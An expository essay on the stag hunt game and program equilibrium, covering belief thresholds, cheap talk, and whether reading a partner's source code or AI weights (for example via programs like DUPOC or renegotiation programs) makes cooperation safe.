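# Reading a partner's code or weights to make cooperation safe in the stag hunt

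## The stag hunt and the fear of cooperating alone

The stag hunt is a game in which two players do best by cooperating but may still fail to cooperate. Without seeing the other's choice, each player chooses between a joint project and a safe option. The joint project has a high payoff if both join and a low one for a player who joins alone, while the safe option has a smaller payoff than successful cooperation. The name comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, where hunters can catch a deer only if every man keeps to his post, but a man who sees a hare run past chases it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same structure in two of David Hume's examples, two men rowing a boat and two neighbours draining a shared meadow, and treats it as a model of the social contract.

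The players in a stag hunt can also be programs. Two companies, for example, might each send software to deal with the other's. Unlike a hunter, software can be copied, so its owner can give the other player a copy to inspect. Before choosing, a player could then read its partner's source code, the numbers inside a trained AI model, or the record of how the model was trained. Whether this makes cooperation safe depends on what made it unsafe in the first place.

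### The payoffs and the belief threshold

In the running example, each player gets 5 if both play stag, a player who plays stag alone gets 0, and anyone who plays hare gets 3. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff for the player who picks the row.

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Play stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Play hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Two of the four cells are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. If both play stag, a player who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 5. If both play hare, a player who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 3.

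So the right choice depends on what the partner will do. Let $p$ be the probability, in a player's own estimate, that the partner plays stag. Stag then pays $5p$ on average and hare pays 3 for certain. Stag is worth playing when $5p \geq 3$, that is, when $p$ is at least 3/5. That number is the belief threshold of the game. For any stag hunt it is

$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}$$

where $R$ is the payoff when both play stag, $S$ the payoff of a lone stag player, $T$ the payoff of a hare player whose partner plays stag, and $P$ the payoff when both play hare. $P-S$ is what a player loses by playing stag against a hare player, and $R-T$ is what it loses by playing hare against a stag player. Here they are 3 and 2, which gives 3/5 again.

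Nothing in this requires a hostile partner. A partner who plays hare takes nothing from the stag player, since it gets 3 either way. It plays hare because it puts the chance of stag below 3/5, and it may do that only because it suspects the first player of the same doubt. Game theorists call this condition strategic uncertainty: both players know the rules and the payoffs, and what they don't know is each other's action. van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, offer a bet as a test of intuition. A player wins $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both come out ahead if both accept, yet van Damme and Carlsson expect many people to hesitate, even after a chance to talk. (The threshold there is 9/10.)

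The equilibrium in which both players play stag is *payoff-dominant* because it pays each of them more than the one in which both play hare. The hare equilibrium is *risk-dominant* when the belief threshold is above one half, meaning that a player who thinks the partner equally likely to play either should play hare. In the running example, such a player expects 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

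John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed risk dominance, justified the even-odds test with an argument that van Damme and Carlsson lay out. An outside observer who knows nothing about the players' beliefs treats each player's $p$ as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A player plays stag when its $p$ is above 3/5, so the observer expects each player to choose stag with probability 2/5. If the players adopt this forecast as their own, stag pays $5 \times 2/5 = 2$ and hare pays 3, so both play hare. Van Damme and Carlsson complain that the starting assumption is somewhat arbitrary, and they reach the same result another way. They assume that each player sees the safe payoff with a slight error, and that this payoff could conceivably be above 5. A player who sees a figure above 5 plays hare regardless. A player who sees a figure just below 5 knows that its partner may well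 have seen one above 5, so it plays hare too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower figures until 2.5, half the stag payoff, where it meets a similar chain of reasoning that works up from very low safe payoffs. The safe payoff in the running example is 3, which is above 2.5, so both players play hare.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 human subjects, none of whom could communicate. The lower the belief threshold, the more of them played stag. The paper reports one minus the threshold, which it calls the "basin of attraction". But the relation is loose. In games with a threshold between 0.5 and 0.9, the share playing stag in the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. A threshold above one half is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make stag impossible.

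### Why certainty is enough here and not in the prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt can differ from the more famous prisoner's dilemma by a single payoff. In *Evolution and the social contract*, Skyrms (2007) gives a table for each game. In both, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection is worth 2, and cooperating alone is worth 1. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 2 in the stag hunt and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms illustrates the difference with two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone sends the boat in circles. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, are very tired, and can camp where they are, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would like to get home but prefers not to row whatever the other does.

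The same change can be made to the running example by raising the payoff of a hare player whose partner plays stag from 3 to 6 and keeping the other payoffs the same. The expected payoff of hare is then $6p + 3(1-p) = 3 + 3p$, while that of stag is still $5p$. Stag would do at least as well as hare only if $p$ were at least 3/2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate gains 1 by defecting.

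That is why an agreement in the prisoner's dilemma needs something to enforce it, such as a court, a penalty or the prospect of future dealings. Game theorists call a game noncooperative when no external mechanism exists to enforce agreements or commitments (van Damme, 2002, *Strategic equilibrium*). An agreement in such a game has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must want to keep it, given that the other will. An agreement to play stag in the stag hunt meets this condition, but an agreement to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma does not. In the stag hunt, a player who became sure that the partner would play stag would do the same out of self-interest.

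Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms takes his prisoner's dilemma and supposes that after every round there is a six in ten chance of another. He lets the players choose between two policies, which are to always defect or to cooperate first and then copy the partner's last move ("tit for tat"). On average over the whole game, two tit-for-tat players get 7.5 each and two defectors get 5 each. A defector who meets tit for tat gets 7, and the tit-for-tat player gets 4. This is a stag hunt with a belief threshold of 2/3, so tit for tat is the better choice only if the partner is more than 2/3 likely to play it too. Repetition lets players punish defection, which they can't do in a single round, but they may still defect for fear of being the only one to cooperate.

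### What a promise is worth

If certainty is all that the players lack, they might simply talk. One says "I will play stag", the other believes it, and both do. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that in some stag hunts the promise is worthless. His game has these payoffs:

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Play stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
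| **Play hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The belief threshold is 7/8, so a player needs to be very sure that its partner will play stag. In the bottom row, a hare player gets 8 if the partner plays stag and 7 if the partner plays hare, because two people chasing hares get in each other's way. So a player who intends to play hare still wants its partner to play stag. It will say "I will play stag", because saying so carries no penalty and might earn it an extra 1. A player who intends to play stag says the same thing, with more at stake, so the listener learns nothing from the statement. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to play stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

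Even a modest doubt about being believed can give a speaker reason to promise stag and then play hare, although keeping a believed promise pays 9. Suppose the speaker thinks the listener will believe the promise and play stag with probability $b$, and will otherwise ignore it and play hare. Keeping the promise pays $9b$ on average, while breaking it pays $8b + 7(1-b) = 7 + b$. Breaking it is therefore better whenever $b$ is below 7/8. For any $b$ above zero, it is also better than announcing hare and playing it, which pays 7.

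Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, accept Aumann's logic but doubt his conclusion. They call a statement of intent *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to carry it out, and *self-signaling* if the speaker wants it to be believed only when it is true. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma is neither, and they agree that talk is useless there. A promise to play stag in Aumann's game is self-committing, since a player who expects to be believed does best to play stag, but it isn't self-signaling. Aumann thinks this makes the promise useless. Farrell and Rabin still "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to get both players to hunt stag, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie.

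They present this as a hunch about listeners. Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, gives it some support. He thinks Aumann treats the players' beliefs as already settled on one equilibrium, when the whole difficulty is that players are uncertain about their partners. He prefers a model in which people start from the naive assumption that speakers tell the truth and reason only a few steps from there. In that model, a speaker who reasons at least two steps says stag, expects the listener to believe it, and plays stag. But Aumann's argument did influence Harsanyi, who with Selten had ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in 1988. Charness recounts that Harsanyi, after thinking about Aumann's paper, decided in 1995 to use risk dominance alone.

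In *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, Baliga and Morris (2002) represent that extra 1 as $x$, the amount a player gains from its partner's cooperation whether or not the player cooperates. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest in a project that returns 100 to each if both invest and nothing to a firm that invests alone. Aumann's objection applies only when $x$ is above zero.

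They then make one firm's cost of investing private. It is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and at 110 the firm will never invest. The other firm's cost is 90, so without talk it can expect at best $\frac{4}{5} \times 10 - \frac{1}{5} \times 90 = -10$ from investing, and it stays out. Suppose the first firm can announce its cost. If $x$ is −1, it can tell the truth, and both firms invest whenever its cost is low. If $x$ is 1, the firm wants the other to invest even when its own cost is high, so it always claims a low cost. The other firm then learns nothing from the claim, and neither ever invests, even though joint investment is worth more to both than when $x$ is −1.

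In Aumann's game $x$ is 8 − 7 = 1, but in the running example it is 3 − 3 = 0. A hare player there gets 3 whatever the partner does, so it gains nothing by luring the partner into stag, and Aumann's argument no longer applies. In a laboratory game of this kind, Charness found that 20 of the 23 senders who played hare had said beforehand that they would. Skyrms reasonably counts both versions as stag hunts, since both have the same tension between risk and mutual benefit, but a hare player can gain from a false promise to play stag only in Aumann's.

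Even so, the running example doesn't make promises reliable. An indifferent player has no reason to lie, but no reason to be honest. Farrell and Rabin concede that ignoring all talk is always consistent with rationality, however strange it would look between people who share a language. And if the partner's stag hunting leaves even slightly more hares for everyone else, the player is no longer indifferent and again has a motive to mislead.

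### From promises to programs

Timing also matters, especially for software. Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the speaker chooses its action before it speaks, and much less clear if it speaks first. *Believing when Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2015) works this out for Aumann's game. If the speaker has not yet chosen, "I will play stag" can be credible, because a speaker who is believed does best by playing stag. If the speaker has already chosen in secret, being believed can no longer change its action. It wants the listener to play stag whichever action it chose, so its words carry no information. The owner of a finished program is in this second position, because the program's action is already fixed when the owner says "My program plays stag."

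Inspection avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on what the owner chooses to say. Here, inspection means any way of learning how a partner will act from what it consists of or how it was built.

A *program* is a text of instructions that a computer follows to turn an input into an output, such as a one-line script that prints "stag" whatever it receives. In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs an action. For example, a player could submit "play stag if the other text is the one-line stag script, and otherwise play hare". A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by replacing its own. In the running example, it is a program equilibrium for both players to submit the one-line stag script, because each earns 5 and no replacement earns more.

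Much of what an AI model does comes from its *weights* rather than from written instructions. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model behaves as its developer wants. Two chatbots can run on the same short piece of code and behave quite differently because their weights differ. A model's *provenance* is the record of how it came to have its weights. It might show, for example, that a company took a publicly available base model, trained it further on negotiation transcripts, and modified it again a month later.

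What sets inspection apart from a promise is the link between the evidence and the action. A player who intends hare can produce exactly the same sentence as a player who intends stag. It can't submit exactly the same program, because the program is what produces the action. If the owner wants hare against a given partner, the submitted text has to output hare against that partner, and anyone able to follow the text can find that out. (An owner could show one program and run another, and in Aumann's game it would have a motive to.)

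If a player starts at even odds and then learns for certain that its partner's program will output stag, its $p$ rises from 1/2 to 1. That is above the threshold of 3/5 in the running example and 7/8 in Aumann's game, so the player chooses stag without any enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where a hare player gets 6 from a cooperating partner, the same player would learn only that defecting will get it 6.

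The first player can easily establish that the one-line script will output stag, because the script ignores its input. Suppose instead that the partner's program takes the first player's program as input and plays stag only if it determines that the first player's program will also play stag. The first player can't predict the partner's move from the partner's code alone, because the move also depends on which program the first player submits and on what the partner's program can determine about it.

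## The view that reading the partner's code is enough

The simplest argument for inspection uses a case where only one player reads the other's code. Player A submits *always-stag*, a one-line script that outputs "stag" whatever it receives, and player B reads the script before choosing. B then knows that stag will give B 5 and hare will give 3, so B plays stag and both players get 5.

A reads nothing in this exchange. Its program always plays stag, with no threat to punish B for playing hare and no promise that depends on what B does. B doesn't have to trust A or be a program, since a person can read the one line of code and see that A will play stag. The chain of doubts that van Damme and Carlsson describe doesn't start, because it requires a partner who might play hare in response to what it has seen or suspects.

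Always-stag is also the best program A can submit to a partner who is going to read it. No program could get A more than 5, the highest payoff in the game, and always-hare would get only 3. If A isn't sure that B will read the program, A still risks hunting stag alone. In effect, reading turns a game in which neither player sees the other's choice into one in which A moves first and B sees that move before choosing. The players have no reason to disagree over who moves first, as they would in some games, because the same outcome is best for both.

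The argument also holds in Aumann's game, but it fails in the prisoner's dilemma version of the running example, because B would read the script and defect, leaving A with 0. To be safe, A needs a program that also reads B's program and chooses its action based on it, and this problem brought code reading into game theory.

### How code reading entered game theory

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, started from an argument by Anatol Rapoport. Two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each can expect the other to cooperate if it does, and both should cooperate. Howard wanted a model in which "the same" had a definite meaning, and replaced the players with programs that receive each other's text. The idea came from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads.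 (A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes the full text of a program.)

Howard's program MIRROR cooperates if its partner's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The more obvious approach is to simulate the partner before deciding, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Howard imagined a tournament of five MIRROR programs and five programs that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. Each program gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A MIRROR program meets four copies of itself and five defectors, so it scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13, while a defector gets 1 point from each of its nine games and scores 9.

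A program can't recognise its own text by holding a complete copy to compare with, because the copy would be as long as the whole program, which also contains other things. Howard solved this with a text in two parts, where the second part is the first part in quotation marks. The program checks that the partner's text begins with the quoted words, and then that the rest consists of the same words in quotation marks. Howard's printed version, written in BASIC, has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines again as data, and a final line that marks the end.

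As the paper was going to press, Howard learned that Preston McAfee had found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces the exact-copy program from McAfee and Howard to a 1998 book by Ariel Rubinstein and then to *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which gave the subject its central term. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

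The proof that two exact-copy programs form a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is short. If both players submit the program, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects, so the player who switched gets at most the payoff of mutual defection. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the running example, switching lowers that player's payoff from 5 to 3 instead of raising it to 6. Tennenholtz also proved a broader theorem. Suppose the players can produce some set of payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, and each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Then some program equilibrium yields those payoffs.

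Howard saw at once that adding a few spaces to one line of the exact-copy program produces a second program that recognises its own copies and defects against the original. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine somebody in a different community writing a slightly different version, so that two programs built to cooperate defect against each other. Oesterheld compared the exact-copy program with four others that researchers had designed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Given suitable settings, the four cooperate with one another, but they and the exact-copy program defect against each other. Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that accepts similar programs as well as identical ones.

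### Why a stag hunt can do without the copy test

In the prisoner's dilemma the copy test removes the reward for defecting. A stag hunt has no such reward, which is why two always-stag programs already form a program equilibrium without either looking at the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove the general rule: if two actions form a Nash equilibrium of a game, the two programs that always take those actions form a program equilibrium. (The rule applies to always-hare too, which is where critics of this view begin.)

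In a stag hunt, the copy test can lower both players' payoffs. An exact-copy program that meets always-stag plays hare because the texts differ, so it gets 3 instead of 5 and its partner gets 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same refusal raises the program's payoff. PrudentBot, one of the programs in Oesterheld's comparison, is designed largely to gain in this way. If it can't prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects, it defects, which lets it exploit partners that cooperate with everyone. In the running example, playing hare against such a partner would lower its payoff from 5 to 3.

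Howard described another program, TAT-FOR-TAT, that suits the stag hunt much better. It runs on a faster computer than its partner, works out what the partner will do against it, and does the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rule lowers the program's payoff against a cooperator, because copying yields 5 and defecting would yield 6. Howard justified the rule by arguing that it would give slower programs a reason to cooperate. The stag hunt requires no such justification. The best reply to either stag or hare is the same move, so a player who correctly predicts its partner's move and copies it gets the highest payoff it can.

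### Always-stag, always-hare and a reader

A *reader* is a program that plays stag only if it establishes that the partner will play stag against it, and otherwise plays hare. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give code for one called DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). DUPOC searches every proof up to a fixed length for one showing that the partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. They wrote DUPOC for the prisoner's dilemma, but its code doesn't use the payoffs, so it behaves the same way in a stag hunt once "cooperate" and "defect" are renamed "stag" and "hare".

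Suppose each player can submit always-stag, always-hare or a reader. The published work on readers concentrates on the prisoner's dilemma, so the table below and the arguments based on it are derived here from the running example's payoffs. Each cell gives the payoff to the row's program.

| | Against always-stag | Against always-hare | Against a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-stag** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
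| **Always-hare** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reader** | 5 | 3 | 5 if two readers reach stag, 3 if they don't |

The last cell has two values because each of the two readers waits to find out what the other will do, and showing how both could end up playing stag requires a separate argument. The conclusion about the three programs is the same for either value.

One program *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well against every program the partner might submit and better against at least one. A player who can't rule out any of the partner's options has no reason to submit a dominated program. If both players reason this way, each can rule out the other's dominated programs, check whether any of the remaining programs are now dominated, and repeat.

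In the first case, two readers that meet both play stag. A reader then gets 5 against always-stag, 3 against always-hare and 5 against another reader. Always-stag gets 5, 0 and 5 against the same opponents, so the reader does better against always-hare and equally well against the other two. Always-hare gets 3 against every opponent, so the reader does equally well against always-hare and better against the other two. Both fixed programs are therefore weakly dominated and are eliminated in the first round. Each player submits a reader, and both play stag.

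If two readers fail to reach stag, a reader gets 5 against always-stag and 3 against always-hare or another reader. It still weakly dominates always-hare, because it does better against always-stag and equally well otherwise. It no longer dominates always-stag, which gets 5 against a reader, so only always-hare is eliminated in the first round. Always-stag now weakly dominates the reader, because it gets 5 against both remaining programs. The reader is eliminated in the second round, both players submit always-stag, and again both play stag. Eliminating the programs in a different order, or for one player before the other, also ends with both playing stag.

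The second round of this second case is the weaker step. In it, a player gives up the reader's protection on the assumption that the partner has certainly given up always-hare. Let $h$ be the chance that the partner submits always-hare and $r$ the chance that it submits a reader. Choosing always-stag over the reader loses 3 with probability $h$ and gains 2 with probability $r$, so it is worthwhile only if $2r \geq 3h$. Leaving aside partners who submit always-stag, at least 3/5 of the rest must therefore be readers, which is the same belief threshold as in the original game. No such threshold applies when two readers reach stag, because the reader is then at least as good as both alternatives whatever the player believes.

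The result is different in the prisoner's dilemma, where playing hare against a stag player yields 6 instead of 3. Always-hare now gets 6 against always-stag, 3 against itself and 3 against the reader. If two readers fail to cooperate, the reader gets 5, 3 and 3 against the same opponents, which is never better and once worse, so the reader is eliminated first. Always-hare then beats always-stag by 6 to 5 and by 3 to 0, and both players defect. If two readers do cooperate, the reader eliminates always-stag in the first round and always-hare in the second, and both players cooperate. The outcome of the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on whether two readers can cooperate, whereas in the stag hunt the elimination leads to stag even if they can't.

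### A reader is as safe as always-hare

The comparison between the reader and always-hare doesn't depend on the list of three programs, which leaves out countless others that a real partner could submit. The proof is again worked out here, except for one step taken from Critch and colleagues.

A reader that makes no mistakes plays either hare or stag against each program X that the partner might submit.

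- If it plays hare it gets 3, because in the running example hare pays 3 whatever the partner does.
- If it plays stag, it has established that X will play stag against it. Since it makes no mistakes, X does play stag, and the reader gets 5.

So the reader gets at least 3 against every X, while always-hare gets exactly 3. The reader gets more than 3 against always-stag, provided it can recognise that program. It therefore weakly dominates always-hare, whatever other programs exist.

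Critch and colleagues prove the step about stag for DUPOC by showing that no partner can defect while DUPOC cooperates with it. DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof that the partner will cooperate, and if the proof system proves only true statements, the partner does cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since confirmed this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They also confirmed that DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, the case where the reader beats always-hare.

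To cooperate, the reader must be allowed long enough proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that a program limited to proofs of ten characters can't prove what even a one-line script will do, but they reckon that one limited to a billion characters certainly can. A reader whose limit is too low finds no proofs, so it plays hare against everyone and gets 3 each time. It misses the chance to cooperate but does no worse than a player that always plays hare, because its safety depends only on never proving anything false.

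This is the best reason for thinking that inspection removes the fear. A player who chooses hare for safety is avoiding the 0 that a lone stag player gets, and a reader that makes no mistakes never gets a 0. The belief threshold therefore no longer matters. A player who thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the partner will submit always-stag, and that it will otherwise submit always-hare, should still prefer the reader, which averages 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.02, compared with 3 for always-hare.

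Reading also helps a few cooperators get started among many hare players. Suppose players meet at random and a share $s$ of them are newcomers, while everyone else plays hare. Newcomers who always play stag get $5s$, which is less than the hare players' 3 until newcomers make up 3/5 of the population. If the newcomers are readers, and two readers reach stag when they meet, they get $5s + 3(1-s) = 3 + 2s$, which is above 3 however few there are. Exact-copy programs would earn the same, since they recognise one another and play hare against the rest.

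### Where the guarantee fails in Aumann's game

The proof assumed that hare's payoff doesn't depend on what the partner does. In Aumann's game, hare gets 8 against a stag player and 7 against a hare player. With only always-stag, always-hare and a reader to choose from, the elimination still ends in stag. But the partner could also submit a program that plays stag against always-hare and hare against everything else. Always-hare gets 8 against that program. The reader correctly predicts that the program will play hare against it, so it plays hare too and gets 7. The reader therefore no longer weakly dominates always-hare, even though it makes no mistake and never gets less than 7.

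It is hard to see why anyone would submit such a program. It gets 0 against always-hare, where playing hare would get 7. If it is the fourth program on the list, always-hare does at least as well against all four and better against always-hare, so the odd program is eliminated in the first round and the argument for stag continues. A program that made up for this loss elsewhere, say through a partner that rewarded its exact text, could survive, and while it did, the reader wouldn't dominate always-hare. So the case for the reader in Aumann's game depends on which other programs are plausible, unlike in the running example.

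Anderlini (1995), in *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games*, concludes by a different argument that McAfee and Howard's set-up, where each program must disclose its true code number, produces cooperation in common interest games. A *common interest game* is one in which a single pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The running example is one because both players do best at 5, 5, and so is Aumann's game, where both do best at 9, 9. The prisoner's dilemma isn't, since a player who defects against a cooperator gets more than they would from mutual cooperation.

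Anderlini's own theorem does not require honest disclosure. Each player submits a program that first sends any number as a message, which makes this cheap talk, and then picks an action in response to the partner's message. There is also a small chance that a player's program is mistakenly replaced with one drawn from a fixed, computable distribution. If that chance is small enough and the distribution includes certain programs, every equilibrium gives both players the best payoff.

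The proof relies on those programs. Each of them plays stag whatever it hears, as always-stag does, and chooses a message that shows it will do so. It lists programs that would sometimes play hare, continuing until those left off the list are together much less likely than it is. It then simulates each listed program to find its message, and sends a number that none of them sends. A program that sometimes plays hare could pass for a stag player only by sending the same number, and none of the likely ones does.

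Suppose the self-revealing program is $x$ times as likely as all the unlisted programs together. A partner who receives its message can then put the probability of stag at $x/(x+1)$ or more. The value of $x$ must be at least 1.5 to reach the threshold of 3/5 in the running example, and at least 7 to reach 7/8 in Aumann's game. The program for Aumann's game therefore needs a longer list, which takes more computation. Anderlini, who credits the point to Andreu Mas-Colell, remarks that a riskier game needs more complex messages.

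The theorem depends heavily on which mistakes are possible. The distribution must include these self-revealing programs and leave out infinitely many of the programs that sometimes play hare. To show that equilibria exist, Anderlini uses a case in which every program that could be swapped in by mistake is cooperative. He concedes that this is unsatisfactory, though distributions that meet the conditions can be arbitrarily close to any other distribution. A partner that can read the true code does not need these conditions, because it can see that always-stag will play stag without inferring it from a message.

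## The view that reading only moves the choice to the level of programs

The reasons to submit always-stag or a reader are much weaker for a player who expects its partner to submit always-hare. Suppose both players submit always-hare and get 3 each. A player who switches to always-stag gets 0. A player who switches to a reader still gets 3, because the reader sees that the partner will play hare and plays hare too. So neither player gains by switching, even if each can read the other's whole program. The players started with two stable outcomes and no assurance about which one they would reach, and both outcomes remain stable when they choose programs instead of actions.

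### Why two always-hare programs remain an equilibrium

Duclaux and colleagues prove that this holds however much information the programs have about each other. In their model, each program receives a belief about its partner, which assigns a probability to every program the partner might have submitted. A *transparency map* determines this belief from the program the partner actually submits. If the belief always puts probability 1 on that program, the partner is fully readable. If the belief is the same whatever the partner submits, it provides no information about the partner's choice. Any map in between is allowed, and the two players can have different maps.

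The theorem is that, for any pair of transparency maps, two programs that each take a fixed action form a program equilibrium if and only if those actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The proof uses only the fact that a fixed-action program ignores its input. Suppose both players submit always-hare, and the player then replaces its program with any program X. The partner's program still outputs hare, whatever X is and whatever information it receives about X. X receives some belief and outputs some action $b$, so the player's payoff is $u(b, \text{hare})$. Because both playing hare is a Nash equilibrium, $u(b, \text{hare}) \leq u(\text{hare}, \text{hare})$. In the running example, the left side is 3 if $b$ is hare and 0 if $b$ is stag, and the right side is 3. The player therefore can't gain by switching to any X, and the same holds for the partner.

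Conversely, if two fixed-action programs form a program equilibrium, neither player gains by switching to another fixed-action program. Such a switch has the same effect as changing the action in the original game, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium there. This is why two always-cooperate programs never form a program equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

The theorem establishes only that a player doesn't gain by leaving mutual hare. A player who leaves it for stag in the original game loses 3, but one who leaves it for a reader in the program game loses nothing, because the reader weakly dominates always-hare in the running example. If reading doesn't reduce the player's payoff, even a tiny chance that the partner will play stag with a reader is a reason to switch. If it does and there is no such chance, the player should keep always-hare. Much of the disagreement about inspection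 is over how players break the tie between always-hare and the reader.

### The folk theorem and its extra equilibria

Program games also have equilibria that the original game lacks. Tennenholtz proves a *folk theorem* about them by adding a plan and a set of punishments to the exact-copy program. The plan assigns each player an action, or probabilities for choosing between actions. The punishments specify how the other players can hold a deviator's payoff as low as possible, whoever the deviator is. The program follows the plan if the texts match and punishes the deviator if they don't.

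In the running example, a player can always get 3 by playing hare, and can get no more than 3 if its partner plays hare. So any plan that gives each player at least 3 is an equilibrium. Suppose the plan is for each player to choose stag with probability 4/5, independently of the other. Each then gets $5 \times \frac{16}{25} + 3 \times \frac{1}{5} = 3.8$. In the original game, a player facing such a partner would switch to always playing stag and get 4. Here the switch changes the program's text, so the partner plays hare and the player gets at most 3. Both players stay at 3.8, although both would prefer 5.

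Other probabilities between 3/5 and 1 give every payoff from 3 to 5. The plan can also give the players different probabilities. If one player always plays stag and the other plays it with probability 4/5, they get 4 and 4.6, respectively. The original game has only three equilibria (both stag, both hare, and one in which each plays stag with probability 3/5), so the program game gives players far more equilibria to choose among.

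Two players seem unlikely to settle on 3.8 when a simpler program would give them both 5, and the theorem doesn't predict that they will. It does show that requiring an equilibrium isn't enough to single out stag. The in-between outcomes also depend on comparing the programs' texts, whereas mutual hare requires neither comparison nor simulation. Cooper and colleagues point out that an earlier family of programs, which simulate the partner instead of comparing texts, can't enforce all of Tennenholtz's equilibria even with two players.

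### Misjudging what the partner will submit

An equilibrium is a pair of programs that are best replies to each other, but players submit their programs without knowing their partner's. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) therefore study *subjective equilibrium* in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In such an equilibrium, each player's program is the best one given that player's beliefs about the partner's program, and those beliefs may be wrong.

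In their example, two people send AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. The first prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. Meeting at a player's favourite slot gives that player 3 and the other 1, meeting at slot 3 gives each of them 1, and not meeting gives both 0. Each player thinks the other has probably submitted a program that yields to any program that always demands the opposite slot, but otherwise insists on its own player's favourite. Given that belief, each player does best by submitting a program that always demands their own favourite. Both do so, and they fail to meet because the programs demand different slots without using their access to each other's code.

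DiGiovanni and colleagues focus mainly on bargaining, where players disagree about which good outcome is best. Players in a stag hunt agree on the best outcome, but they can still misjudge each other. Suppose the first player expects a reader and submits always-stag, which would get 5 against a reader. The second expects always-hare and submits always-hare. Each program is a best reply to what its owner expects, yet the first player gets 0 and the second gets 3, which is worse than mutual hare, where both get 3. The first player would also have got 3 by submitting a reader. An accurate, free reader therefore protects its owner from the owner's mistaken beliefs, but it can't make the partner submit a better program.

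DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a repair using programs that can *renegotiate*. Each program contains a default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. When two renegotiation programs meet, each computes the outcome their defaults would produce against each other. If that outcome is inefficient (some other outcome is better for at least one player and worse for neither) and their rules give the same improvement, both programs play their part in it. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the meeting example, both rules could replace every clash with slot 3, so each player gets 1 instead of 0.

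This suits the stag hunt better than it suits bargaining. A clash over the meeting has three possible improvements, and the players rank them differently. In the running example, the only improvement on mutual hare is mutual stag. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player weakly prefers to accept renegotiation at least up to the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Mutual stag is the only efficient outcome in the running example and gives each player 5, so their result favors renegotiating to it.

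The proof that players always renegotiate assumes that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose a renegotiation program, and that partners are certain not to punish it for doing so. This is again the tie faced by a player who expects always-hare from its partner. The programs must also be able to recognise each other as renegotiation programs from their text, so the people who write them must share a template.

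### When cooperative programs don't recognise each other

Two authors who both want stag can still write programs that play hare against each other. This happens, for example, when each program plays stag only against an exact copy of itself and the two programs differ by a few spaces. In the running example, each author then gets 3 instead of 5.

Oesterheld shows that programs do better when they test what a partner will do instead of how its code is written. The four designs that cooperate with one another in his comparison are DUPOC and three others:

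- CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") looks for a proof of a weaker claim than DUPOC does, that if it cooperates then the partner will too.
- PrudentBot looks for the same proof as DUPOC, and for another that the partner defects against always-defect with at least some probability $\theta$.
- The $\epsilon$-grounded Fair Bot cooperates outright with a small probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise runs the partner's program against itself and copies the result.

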